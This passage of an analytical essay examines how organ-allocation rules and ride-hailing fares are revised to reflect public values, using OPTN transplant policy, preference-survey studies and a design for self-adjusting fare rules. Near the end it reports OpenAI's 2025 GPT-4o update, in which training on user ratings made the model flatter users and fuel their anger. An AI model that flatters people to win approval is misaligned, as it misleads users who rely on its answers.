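George Mallory, who directed a children's lung transplant programme in Houston, estimated that children might receive about 10 of the nearly 2,000 sets of lungs that went to adults each year. He told ABC News that this was "a drop in the bucket". His estimate is a good answer to people worried about the system as a whole, but not to an adult who would have received one of those ten sets.

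### What the exception achieved

In its first year, the review board approved exceptions for 12 children at five hospitals. During that time 49 children under 12 were actively waiting for lungs at some point. By 13 June 2014 all 12 had left the list, and OPTN's *Proposal for Adolescent Classification Exception for Pediatric Lung Candidates* (2014) gives the outcomes:

| Outcome | Children |
|---|---|
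| Transplant from a donor under 12 | 5 |
| Transplant from a donor aged 12 to 17 | 1 |
| Transplant from an adult donor | 1 |
| Died | 3 |
| Removed as too ill for a transplant | 1 |
| Removed for another reason | 1 |

The five children in the first row would have had priority for those lungs under the old rule. The child who received an adolescent's lungs might have received them under that rule too. *How Many Children Benefited from Lung Transplant Rule Tweak?*, an ABC News report carried by East Idaho News in March 2014, concluded that only Sarah had definitely benefited. The three later months of data did not change that conclusion.

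Surgeons may have refused offers of adult lungs for some of the other children, since they often have to cut such lungs down to fit. The family had told the court that the adult donor pool was more than 50 times larger than the children's. SRTR later estimated that removing the age limit could make the pool of potential donors ten times larger, but added that not every donor would suit a given child.

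Of the 6,417 individuals who responded to the consultation, 6,363 supported the exception and 18 opposed it. Some supporters said that children should always come first. Opponents replied that a child with an exception had two chances of an offer, while adults could not ask for priority for children's lungs. Of the network's 19 committees, 2 were in favour and 17 took no position. The rule affected a few dozen children a year, so the number of responses probably reflects the publicity as much as settled opinion, and hardly anyone spoke for the adults on the list.

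On 23 June 2014 the board made the exception permanent. Neither a year's experience nor an analysis of the waiting list had shown much benefit or harm. Keeping the exception was defensible on those facts, because it let doctors make a case for an unusual patient with very little harm to others.

### A formula that made patients look healthier

Doctors judge kidney function by estimating how quickly the kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product, from the blood. A lower result, called the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), means worse function. In 1999 researchers changed the eGFR equation to give Black patients higher results than other people with the same blood test result, age and sex. They relied on studies with few Black participants and on a false belief about differences in creatinine, which doctors attributed to muscle mass. HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased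 Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* puts the increase at about 16% to 18%.

The adjustment mattered because waiting time is one of the most important factors in getting a kidney, and patients not yet on dialysis start to build it up only when their eGFR falls to 20 or below. A Black patient could therefore be as ill as a white patient but start building up waiting time years later.

In 2021 a joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended an equation for estimating kidney function that does not use race. Its members and their colleagues had not all agreed on removing it. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* describes a "duel over accuracy" in which some doctors saw the removal as an unscientific concession to campaigners, while others thought it was unscientific to sort patients into two races.

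OPTN banned race-based equations for its own purposes from 27 July 2022. The ban protected future patients, but those already on the list kept the dates the old equation had given them. On 5 December the board voted unanimously to correct those dates, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* (2023). The policy took effect a month later. Every kidney programme had until 3 January 2024 to check its list, notify its patients and submit corrections, and must still check new patients as they register. OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* says the network can refer non-compliant programmes to its professional standards committee.

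### Backdating one patient

To win a correction, a hospital must find an old test result that was above 20 with the race adjustment and would have been 20 or below without it. SRTR (2024) explains that the patient's waiting time then starts from the date of that test. Suppose a Black patient who has never been on dialysis had these results, with an adjustment of 16%:

| Blood test | eGFR without race | eGFR with race |
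|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 19 | 22.0 |
| March 2020 | 18 | 20.9 |
| March 2021 | 17 | 19.7 |

Under the old equation, a patient who qualified in March 2021 had waited two years by March 2023. A test from March 2019, however, already gives a race-neutral result below 20. If the hospital finds that test, her waiting time doubles to four years, and she moves ahead of an otherwise identical patient who has waited three.

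The extra time she gets depends on which test records the hospital can find. If it finds the 2020 test but not the 2019 one, she gets one extra year instead of two. If it finds neither, she gets none, even though the old equation harmed her just as much.

### The measured effects

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published a national study of the policy in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. They analysed transplant records from January 2022 to June 2025 for 181,314 kidney candidates, 31.1% of whom were Black. HealthDay (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates received corrections, with a median gain of 1.7 years of waiting time. The corrections totalled 51,061 years, an average of about 2.4 years per corrected candidate, so some must have gained much more than the median.

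The researchers compared the trends in transplant rates before and after January 2023 and measured the jump between them. Among Black candidates, the rate rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings, then declined by 0.10 per 1,000 each month. Among all other candidates, the rate did not jump significantly (0.6 per 1,000) and declined at the same pace. Because both rates fell equally fast, the decline does not show that Black candidates lost their gain relative to everyone else, although HCPLive presented it as a sign that the gains had stalled.

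A jump that occurs just as a policy begins, and only in the affected group, is fairly good evidence that the policy caused it. It is not proof, because hospitals were changing other things too. The ban on race-based equations had begun less than six months earlier, and hospitals that were searching Black patients' records may also have started to follow those patients more closely.

The study estimated a small rise in the transplant rate for other candidates, and L. Ebony Boulware, a physician who wrote a commentary on it, said the findings suggest that better care for Black patients did not harm people of other races. The estimate is reassuring, but the overall transplant rate was also increasing during the study, which could have hidden a modest loss. A patient who moves up a list passes somebody, but if every extra kidney for Black candidates had come from the other candidates, the others'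 rate would have fallen by only about 2.4 per 1,000, because there are more than twice as many of them. A patient who moved down because someone else's date was corrected lost only an advantage that the faulty equation had created.

By June 2025, 7,484 of the patients with corrections (about 35%) had received a kidney. Many of them would have eventually received one without the extra time. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* says further research is needed on longer-term outcomes and on why hospitals applied the policy so unevenly.

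### Who did not get the time back

Fewer than one in three Black candidates received a correction, which surprised Khazanchi. CU Anschutz describes a separate analysis with a similar result, in which 32% of Black candidates' listings were corrected in the first year. Some of the remaining candidates had no earlier test to correct, so they did not miss out unfairly. They first learned of their kidney disease when their organs failed and they needed dialysis at once. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), Khazanchi suggested that another reason was that some hospitals had more staff and money than others to search for old records, which might be in another health system or another part of the country.

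Both percentages are shares of all Black candidates or their listings, so neither measures how many eligible patients went uncorrected. The uncorrected group includes both eligible patients whose old test nobody found and patients who never qualified.

The network's 2025 proposal aimed to make hospitals' searches for old tests more consistent. Besides notifying patients, hospitals would have to record which sources they search, such as dialysis centres and outside laboratories, and what they found. These records would expose a careless search, but they could not replace a test that a laboratory had deleted or one that a patient without a regular doctor never had.

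### One patient and a class of patients

The two revisions differ in almost every respect:

| | Children's lungs | Kidney waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Who prompted it | One family, the media, politicians and a judge | Doctors, patients and critics of race-based medicine |
| Evidence at the time | Miscalculated death rates | Expert review of the equation |
| Form | An exception that a hospital could request | A ban, and a duty to check every patient |
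| People reached | 12 children in the first year | 21,119 candidates in two and a half years |
| Clearest result | One transplant from an adult donor | 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates |
| Repair of past harm | None | Lost time restored, where records survived |

The Murnaghans' campaign appealed to emotion and used bad statistics, but it also exposed a real gap in the rule, which gave doctors no way to argue that a particular child could use larger lungs. In the kidney case, studies could show that the equation overstated Black patients' kidney function, but not that the network owed those patients their lost years of waiting time. That was a moral judgement about repairing harm, and the board could have fixed the equation without making it.

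The form of the remedy probably mattered more than what prompted it. An exception helps patients whose doctors know about it and apply, while a duty to check everyone should reach patients who have never heard of the policy. In practice, the difference in reach was smaller than the raw counts of 12 and 21,119 suggest, because the waiting lists differed in size. The exception reached 12 of the 49 children who were waiting, or 24%, and the duty to check led to corrections for about 32% of Black candidates' listings. These percentages don't measure success, because the first group was small and chosen by doctors, and many in the second were not eligible.

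Two cases also cannot prove that a slow, expert procedure treats people more fairly than a public campaign. The kidney adjustment remained in use for 23 years after its introduction, and for most of that time the network did not use its committees, comment periods or board votes to remove it. The patients it harmed went as unnoticed as the adults who might have received Sarah's lungs, and many died or went onto dialysis before anyone counted them. If one patient's case had been widely publicised in 2005, the adjustment might have been corrected sooner, or that patient might have received an exception while the equation stayed in place.

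To find out which is more likely, researchers would have to compare many revisions, along with the complaints that led to no revision. Under OPTN's procedure, staff are to record every proposed change and who suggested it, including changes that no committee takes up.

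## Calculating priorities from people's moral judgements

OPTN's committees read public comments and then decide for themselves how much each consideration should count. Some researchers have tried a more direct method, in which people choose between imaginary patients and a statistical model calculates the weights from their choices.

### Eight imaginary kidney patients

Kidney exchange helps patients who have a willing donor but can't use that donor's kidney. If Ana's brother is compatible with Ben, and Ben's wife is compatible with Ana, the two pairs can swap donors. A program searches a pool of such pairs for the set of swaps that gives the most people a kidney. Sometimes several sets tie, and the choice between them has to depend on something other than the number of transplants.

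In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used survey answers to break these ties. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. First, 100 people each named four facts about a patient that an allocation policy morally ought to consider, and four that it ought not to. Age was the fact most often named as one to consider (80 answers for, 10 against), followed by health-related behaviour such as drinking (53 to 5), general health (44 to 9) and having dependants (18 to 5). The researchers kept only the top three.

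They then gave each attribute two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. That makes eight profiles and 28 possible pairs. Another 289 people judged all 28 pairs, choosing each time who should get the only kidney.

| Age | Drinking | Other health | Share of comparisons won | Weight |
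|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | Healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Heavy | Healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | Healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Heavy | Cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Heavy | Healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Heavy | Cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

The weights come from the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each comparison as a contest between two players:

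chance that people choose *i* over *j* = weight of *i* ÷ (weight of *i* + weight of *j*)

Software finds the weights that best fit all 8,092 choices, with the top profile's weight fixed at 1. A healthy 30-year-old who drinks heavily has a weight of 0.103, and a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks has a weight of 0.070. The predicted share of people who would choose the younger patient is 0.103 ÷ (0.103 + 0.070), or about 60%.

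The weights measure how reliably people prefer one patient to another, not how much more they value that patient's life. The top profile has about four times the weight of the second because roughly four people in five would choose it over the second, though they might all find the choice difficult.

### Breaking ties between matchings

The adapted program runs twice. The first run ignores the profiles and finds the largest possible number of transplants. The second picks the set of swaps with the highest total weight from those that reach this number. The program therefore never gives up a transplant to help a patient with a higher weight. Freedman and colleagues used the weights only to break ties because they had not asked anyone whether, for example, one young patient should come before two old ones.

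They tested the program in 20 simulations of an exchange, each covering five years. About 62% of pairs found a match with or without the weights. But with the weights, patients with the most popular profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the least popular. Nearly all the change affected pairs who were hard to match because of their blood types, such as those with a type O patient. The other pairs had plenty of possible partners, so they rarely missed out on a kidney because of a tie-break.

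The researchers then replaced the weights with evenly spaced ones, running from 1 down to 0.993 in the same order, and the results hardly changed. In a tie between two patients, only the order of the weights matters. Their size can matter when the tie is between groups of patients. If one group has the first and last profiles and the other has the second and third, the original weights favour the first group (1.003 against 0.339), while the evenly spaced ones favour the second (1.997 against 1.993). The simulation suggests that such conflicts had little effect overall.

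Freedman and colleagues offered this work as a proof of concept and advised against using their weights in a real exchange. They wrote that a real system would need finer categories than two ages, expert medical advice, and input from patients, donors and surgeons.

### Models that vote on food deliveries

In WeBuildAI (2019), Lee and colleagues gave the choice to people who had a stake in the outcome. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers deliver donated food to organisations such as food pantries. Hundreds of organisations could receive any given donation.

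The participants were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, according to *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017). Many answered up to 100 questions about which of two organisations should get a delivery. Models built from their answers predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy.

When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings with the Borda rule, as *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) explains. With three candidates, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. Suppose three models rank a pantry first, a school second and a shelter third, while two rank the school first, the shelter second and the pantry third. The school wins with 7 points to the pantry's 6 and the shelter's 2, although three of the five models put the pantry first.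 The rule favours options that many people find acceptable, sometimes over the one that a majority prefers.

*The Right to AI* (2025) cites WeBuildAI as evidence that participation can bring an algorithm's results closer to local values. The models' accuracy shows that ordinary participants can supply usable ones. It is less clear how much the charity came to rely on the votes for its daily deliveries.

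### Points for lungs and kidneys

OPTN has used pairwise comparisons to help design policy. Its older rules sorted patients into classes with hard boundaries, such as inside or outside a circle around the donor's hospital. Under the newer approach, continuous distribution, each patient gets a score out of 100, the sum of their points for several goals. Someone has to decide how many points each goal is worth.

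In the summer of 2020, the network asked the transplant community to compare six goals for lung allocation, two at a time, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). The analytic hierarchy process turns such ratings into weights. For example, if there were only two goals and urgency was rated three times as important as survival, urgency would get 75% of the weight and survival would get 25%.

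Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, reports the answers of 196 people, who spent an average of eight minutes answering. The last column below comes from OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) and gives the weights the network later used. The table omits the goals of helping patients who are biologically hard to match and people who once donated an organ.

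| Goal | Old rule (estimated) | Lung Committee | Participants | Score in use until 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 7% | 27% | 18% | 25% |
| Survival after the transplant | 3% | 10% | 19% | 25% |
| Access for patients under 18 | 4% | 26% | 22% | 20% |
| Efficient placement (mainly short distances) | 81% | 9% | 10% | 10% |

The 81% overstates how much distance mattered under the old rule, because it comes from comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. More realistic distances gave a much lower figure.

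The Lung Committee did not simply adopt the participants' weights. Minutes of its 15 October meeting (OPTN, 2020) record that staff asked members to compare their own answers with the community's and to explain the merits of views they disagreed with. The members then planned to repeat the exercise and choose scenarios for SRTR to model. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) presented the proposal to the board, and the new system began in March 2023.

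The participants may have influenced the balance between urgency and survival. The committee had first favoured urgency by about three to one, but the final score weighted the two about equally, as several groups of participants had. But the modelling could also have changed committee members' minds. Participants were also asked about survival one year after a transplant, while the final score used five years, and some had commented that they would give longer survival more weight.

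A similar exercise for kidneys in early 2022 had 431 participants. Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, reports that they ranked medical urgency first of eight goals and efficient placement last. Their answers have had less effect. HRSA's *A Year in Review* says that the agency directed the network to pause related work on continuous distribution until it had dealt with organs being allocated out of order.

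### Who answers, and what they can choose

In the lung exercise, 44% of participants worked at transplant hospitals and 31% were patients, a category that included relatives and donors. Two-thirds of this group were transplant recipients or their families, and only 17% were people waiting for a transplant or their families. Recipients know a lot about transplants, but most are no longer competing for an organ. Many of the patients lived around Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part. In the kidney exercise, patients made up only 10% of participants and the general public 1%.

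The lung percentages above weight six groups of participants equally. This keeps hospital staff from dominating the result, but it means about ten members of the public count as much as 86 hospital professionals. Those members of the public favoured survival over urgency by 64% to 36%, nearly the reverse of the old lung score's formula. Alcorn warned the committee that the exercise was "not a public opinion survey", and staff said that informed participation mattered more than a large sample. That approach is sensible for collecting reasons, but it can't establish a public norm.

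The choice of attributes also affects the result. Freedman and colleagues mentioned age as an example in their instructions, which probably helped it rank first. Only nine of their participants suggested considering a patient's criminal record, but the researchers acknowledge that many more might have agreed if asked directly. Once a survey includes criminal records, a model can give them a weight. Participants in the lung exercise could not give weight to quality of life after a transplant because it was not among the options.

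Even small wording changes can matter. Four days after the kidney exercise opened, staff revised the description of "a very nearby candidate" to make clear that the other patient was a very long flight away. People who had already answered may have had a shorter trip in mind.

A survey can also measure a moral view accurately without justifying it. Participants in Freedman and colleagues' study preferred to give a kidney to a light drinker with cancer in remission rather than to a healthy heavy drinker of the same age. They may have expected heavy drinkers to do worse after a transplant, a prediction doctors could check. Or they may have thought heavy drinkers deserved a kidney less, and a patient could reasonably object to a rule based on that judgement.

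### Disagreement behind the averages

Patients and hospital professionals in the lung exercise gave extreme answers on both sides of the choice between urgency and survival, but their average ratings showed only moderate preferences. If half of a group thinks urgency is nine times as important as survival and the other half thinks survival is nine times as important as urgency, the average gives the two goals equal weight, although nobody in the group holds that view. Experts can be just as divided. The minutes of an earlier workgroup, also from OPTN (2020), record that some members strongly favoured urgency over priority for children, some strongly favoured the reverse, and others weighted them equally.

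The kidney exchange program turns a modest majority preference into a fixed rule. The model predicts that 60% of people would choose the young heavy drinker over the old light drinker, but the program selects the young one in every such tie, so the other 40% never get the outcome they would choose.

Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, tried to give minority views some influence. She estimated how people's values vary and drew a new set of weights at random for each pair that joined the exchange, instead of using one set throughout. In simulations, this matched patients who ranked higher in the sampled preferences, without reducing the number of transplants. That success was partly guaranteed, because the program maximised the same sampled preferences that she used to judge it. Two identical patients can also fare differently because the program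 happened to sample different values.

WeBuildAI keeps each person's model separate until the vote. People still disagree, but the organisers can see whose views lost and whether the same group loses every time.

### The same question on another day

People also sometimes answer the same moral question differently when asked again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, and the same six cases appeared in every session with their details in a different order. The main results come from 52 people in the larger of two studies.

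When one patient had a clear advantage, participants gave their usual answer about 99% of the time. In three controversial cases, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. Of the 52 participants, 47 changed their answer to at least one repeated case. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time has about a 24% chance of giving different answers on two separate days (2 × 0.86 × 0.14), so asking people only once can easily record an answer they don't usually give.

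In one of the controversial cases, a transplant would give the first patient 10 more years of life and the second 20, but the first had waited longer and had an elderly dependant. People chose the first patient 53% of the time. That figure alone doesn't show whether they were split into two firm camps or had no strong preference. A policy favouring either patient would go against the convictions of about half the public if there were two firm camps, but would conflict much less with people's convictions if most had no strong preference.

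Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. In the controversial cases, people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones. They also wavered more when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients about equally. This is a problem for anyone calculating weights, because close cases reveal the most about the point at which a person's preference switches from one patient to the other.

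Boerstler and colleagues also built a separate model of each person's choices in each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of possible cases, and models of two different people agreed on about 73%. Imperfect modelling accounts for some of this inconsistency, since even models of a simulated person who followed a fixed rule agreed on only about 89% of cases.

A larger study by several of the same researchers, *Moral Change or Noise?*, found similar instability among 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, 6% to 20% of their answers to a repeated case differed from their usual choice. For the least stable participants, models trained on one session generally became less accurate over time. Some other participants relied increasingly on the one fact they cared about most. They may have worked out what they believed or been tired of answering 60 questions.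 The researchers conclude that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, and that surveys should also ask people for their reasons.

Correcting statistically for people's inconsistent judgements doesn't seem to be enough. Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, added a measure of each person's consistency to models of a group's choices. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, and in some tests it fell.

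In all three papers, people without a direct stake answered questions about imaginary patients, and none of the papers tracked their answers for more than about two weeks. The results show how much answers fluctuate in the short term, but they can't show how quickly a society's view of fair allocation changes over years.

### Keeping the weights current

Changing the lung score is technically easy. Valapour et al. describe it as modular, so that the network can adjust each part to reflect the transplant community's current values. But when the board made an emergency change in November 2025, it was trying to reduce the number of lungs going to patients out of order. The board raised the weight of efficient placement from 10% to 15% and cut the other weights in proportion, hoping that simpler logistics would help.

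Raising the weight on efficiency by five points can change who gets an organ. Suppose a nearby patient earns 48 points for the other goals and 90% of the points available for efficiency, while a distant patient earns 54 points for the other goals and 40% of those for efficiency. Under the old weights, the distant patient leads by 58 to 57. Under the new ones, the nearby patient leads by 58.8 to 57, even without the board's change to the scale for measuring distance. The finding that exact weights hardly matter in Freedman and colleagues' tie-breaks therefore doesn't extend to a score whose weights determine the patients' order.

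Participants in both of the network's exercises had ranked efficiency last. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) complained that the board appeared to have overridden the Lung Committee's unanimous recommendations, and said that the problem had largely resolved itself. Many people who commented on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* also objected. Nobody had asked the 2020 participants what to do if hospitals departed from the list. The board could cite this in its defence, but it was a reason to ask them before acting.

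An organisation would need to plan repeat surveys to keep its weights in line with public norms. Federal rules already require the network to review its allocation policies periodically. A survey about every three years would be frequent enough to detect a lasting change, with an extra one if a new treatment altered the facts behind the questions. A survey held just after a case like Sarah Murnaghan's should be repeated some months later, before anyone acts on it. *The Right to AI* warns that repeated consultations without visible results can wear participants out, which is a reason not to ask too often.

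Each round should include a new random sample, to show what the public thinks now, and a panel of returning participants, to show whether individuals have changed their minds. Patients still waiting for an organ should have a larger role than they had in 2020. The organisers should report these patients' answers separately, so that averaging doesn't hide any disagreement between them and other participants.

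How large a shift must be to be meaningful depends on how often people change their answers anyway. Suppose 400 people choose between an urgent patient and one likely to live longer. Two weeks later, 20% of them switch, half in each direction, so the overall result stays the same. Three years later, 18% have switched from their original answer to the patient likely to live longer, and 8% have switched the other way. The net shift is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5. This net shift is much better evidence of a changed norm than the 26% who switched. With a new sample of 400 each time, the margin would be about 7 points.

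A real shift in people's judgements may still make no practical difference. The organisation should run the new weights on past waiting lists to see which patients would move up or down, and by how much. A change that keeps the profiles in the same order can usually wait if the system only breaks ties, but even a small change may deserve a full review in a points system.

The organisation also needs to know whether people changed their answers because they learned something, for example that transplants now last longer, or because they got used to the score's weights. The views of people who have never lived with the rule would be a useful check, as with prices.

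## Algorithms that would adjust themselves

Staff at Uber and Lyft lowered the Brooklyn fares by hand. Dolata and Schwabe imagined algorithms that would do this themselves by detecting dissatisfaction and adapting to the ideas of fairness that emerge in a debate. Rahwan had earlier suggested using sentiment analysis of social media to measure how people react to different moral violations by AI systems and to help track changes in public attitudes.

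Nobody in this line of research describes a pricing or allocation algorithm in use that rewrites its own rule in response to moral criticism. Work on aligning AI with human values is also mostly at an early stage. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers from before December 2023 and found that the field consisted largely of new methods and proposed ways to think about the problem.

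Rahwan endorses the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly's description of "algorithmic regulation", which requires a deep understanding of the desired outcome, real-time measurement of whether the system is achieving it, algorithms that adjust to new data, and a periodic check of the algorithms themselves. Rahwan adds that agreeing on the desired outcome is itself a hard problem. A fare rule that followed public debate would have to solve that problem automatically too, because it would use its measurements to set its goal as well as to track its progress.

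### A design for a self-adjusting fare rule

Such a system would need at least six parts. The settings in this example are invented.

| Part | Example for a ride-hailing company |
|---|---|
| Signals | Public posts and in-app messages about fares from the past few hours |
| Classifier | Software that labels each message a moral objection, a moral defence or neither |
| Aggregation rule | A formula that turns the labels into one result, such as "object" or "accept" |
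| Trigger | The result must stay the same for 30 minutes |
| Bounded change | The maximum surge moves by one step, and never above five times the ordinary fare |
| Log | A record of the messages, labels, result and change, with times |

The classifier has to separate moral objections from ordinary annoyance. "Sixty dollars again, just my luck" is annoyance, while "nobody should profit from a shooting" is a moral objection. "Disgusting" could be either. It learns the distinction from examples that people have labelled, so their judgement determines which complaints count.

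Even an accurate classifier would wrongly flag many messages, because most messages are not reasoned objections. Suppose the 193 reasoned objections to the Brooklyn surge were separate posts among the 2,043 collected, and the classifier caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged 10% of the other 1,850. It would flag 174 real objections and 185 false ones.

Counting objections also leaves out people's suggestions. In 62 of the Brooklyn statements, the writer discussed how the companies could adapt their algorithms, for example by passing the full surge on to drivers or keeping drivers out of dangerous areas. A system that can only raise or lower the maximum surge cannot make either change.

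### One debate, two results

The Brooklyn figures show how much depends on the aggregation rule. Here are two that a designer might reasonably choose:

| Aggregation rule | Brooklyn figures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority of reasoned statements | 218 call the surge justified, 193 unjustified | The surge stays |
| End the surge after 100 reasoned objections | 193 objections | The surge ends |

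Under the first rule, the debate works as a vote, and under the second, it works as an alarm. A designer could reasonably defend the vote on the grounds that critics should not get their way just because they are loud, or the alarm on the grounds that people stranded near a shooting may be a small minority with a serious grievance. Nothing in the data shows which choice is right, so the person who picks the aggregation rule makes the moral decision, probably months before anyone posts a complaint. That decision includes the threshold, because an alarm set at 200 objections would have left the surge in place.

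The classifier can change the result too. Some arguments for the surge only excused it, by blaming automation (69) or the difficulty of programming for such an event (17). Dolata and Schwabe observe that people who cited the difficulty seemed to accept that the surge might be unfair. The majority would be against the surge if the classifier ignored such excuses and at least 26 of the 218 statements contained nothing else.

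Both calculations also use the complete collection of posts. Almost 98% of them appeared within 40 hours of the shooting, but Uber announced its cap after less than four hours. A live system deciding at noon would have had only the posts written by then.

### Delay and oscillation

A system that waits for complaints cannot act before people complain. In Brooklyn, the first widely discussed complaint came two hours after the shooting, and Uber's cap came two hours after that. Perfect software might have eliminated the second delay, but not the first.

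Gradual changes in public norms cause a different kind of delay. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, when a person's values change at a steady speed, an assistant with learning rate λ trails behind them by a constant amount:

gap = speed of change ÷ λ

Suppose the share of riders who object to a threefold fare rises by one percentage point a week, and a system with a λ of 0.1 updates its estimate weekly. The estimate will always be 10 points too low, which puts it ten weeks behind. Raising λ to 0.5 cuts the delay to two weeks but makes the system more sensitive to passing moods. If the random errors in the weekly readings are independent, the typical error they cause in the estimate rises from about 23% to about 58% of the error in a single reading.

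Delay can also make the rule swing back and forth. Suppose that riders object to the price whenever fares reach four times the ordinary level. At twice the ordinary level or less, too few drivers come out and riders object to the wait. At three times, nobody objects. Every half hour the system moves the fare by one step in the direction that the objections call for. The table compares a system that reads objections immediately with one that reads them an hour late:

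| Half-hours elapsed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fare multiple, no delay | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fare multiple, one-hour delay | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Without the delay, the fare settles at three times the ordinary level after an hour. With the delay, the system keeps reacting to fares it has already changed, so the fare rises and falls in a five-hour cycle for as long as conditions stay the same. Waiting longer between changes would stop the swings, but riders would pay the wrong fare for longer.

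### Gaming and silence

People who know how the system works can manipulate it. Under the majority rule, 26 extra objections would have reversed the Brooklyn result, and a small group of riders could write those in a few minutes. Critics can also set off the alarm with invented objections, but drivers who want the surge to continue cannot cancel it, however many posts they write.

The commenter who proposed an emergency checkbox for riders suggested banning anyone who abused it. That might deter individuals, but somebody would have to tell lies from honest mistakes. The company could instead count only riders with a record of past trips. This would make fake objections more expensive but exclude people who never ride because they can't afford the fares.

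Complaints can be a misleading signal even when nobody cheats, because a system designed to reduce them can succeed by overcharging people who rarely complain. Suppose it overcharges 100 riders in a district where 40% of those affected complain. Moving the same overcharge to a district where 10% complain cuts complaints from 40 to 10, although just as many riders pay too much. Software can do this without any intent to exploit anyone, just by trying different fares and keeping the ones that bring fewer complaints. Norm drift would reduce complaints further, since people object less to prices they have grown used to.

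In their simulation, Tomašev and colleagues found a similar problem, which they call a trust trap. People's use of an assistant depended on how well it matched their own values, not on whether those values still suited their circumstances. After an extreme and sudden change, people whose assistants influenced them strongly stayed stuck with outdated values but kept using the assistants, so usage alone would have shown little sign of the problem.

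### Who answers for the change?

Rahwan notes that a person held accountable for harm done by an automated system has a reason to prevent it. He allows that this person may be at a distance, such as a programmer in a years-long development cycle.

A self-adjusting rule would make it easier for a company to avoid blame. As well as blaming the program for a fare, the company could say that the public had asked for the new rule. This excuse would be weak, because the company would have chosen the signals, the threshold and the size of the permitted change. A log would help an investigator trace how those choices led to a particular fare, but the company would still need to name someone responsible for the system who could apologise and pay refunds.

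### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

The closest documented case of user feedback distorting a deployed system's behaviour is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

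OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. It calls this an early assessment and says only that user feedback probably amplified the problem.

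OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. The model's results on standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the users' response. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal the company had added to the training. A model that had learned to win approval was therefore likely to do well in it.

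OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

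A self-adjusting fare rule would differ from this case in several ways:

- People at OpenAI chose the new signal, trained the model and approved its release. The fare system would skip the approval.
- ChatGPT's users rated answers that they had received themselves, and a flattering answer to one user took nothing from another. A lower fare for one rider may mean that someone else gets no ride.
- A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer. The fare system would need to know whether people thought a price was wrong, which is harder to infer from a click or a post.
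- OpenAI could restore the old model, although that did not undo any harm from the advice it had already given. A ride-hailing company can refund a fare, but it can't give a stranded rider the trip she missed. An allocation algorithm that sent a kidney to the wrong patient could not take it back.

A company that used complaints to adjust its fares would repeat OpenAI's mistake if it also tested the new fares by counting complaints. It would need separate evidence, such as an audit of who paid what.

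Adding a measure of flattery to their model, Tomašev and colleagues show how satisfaction can hide an error:

chance of using the assistant = e^(−5 × (1 − *s*) × gap²)

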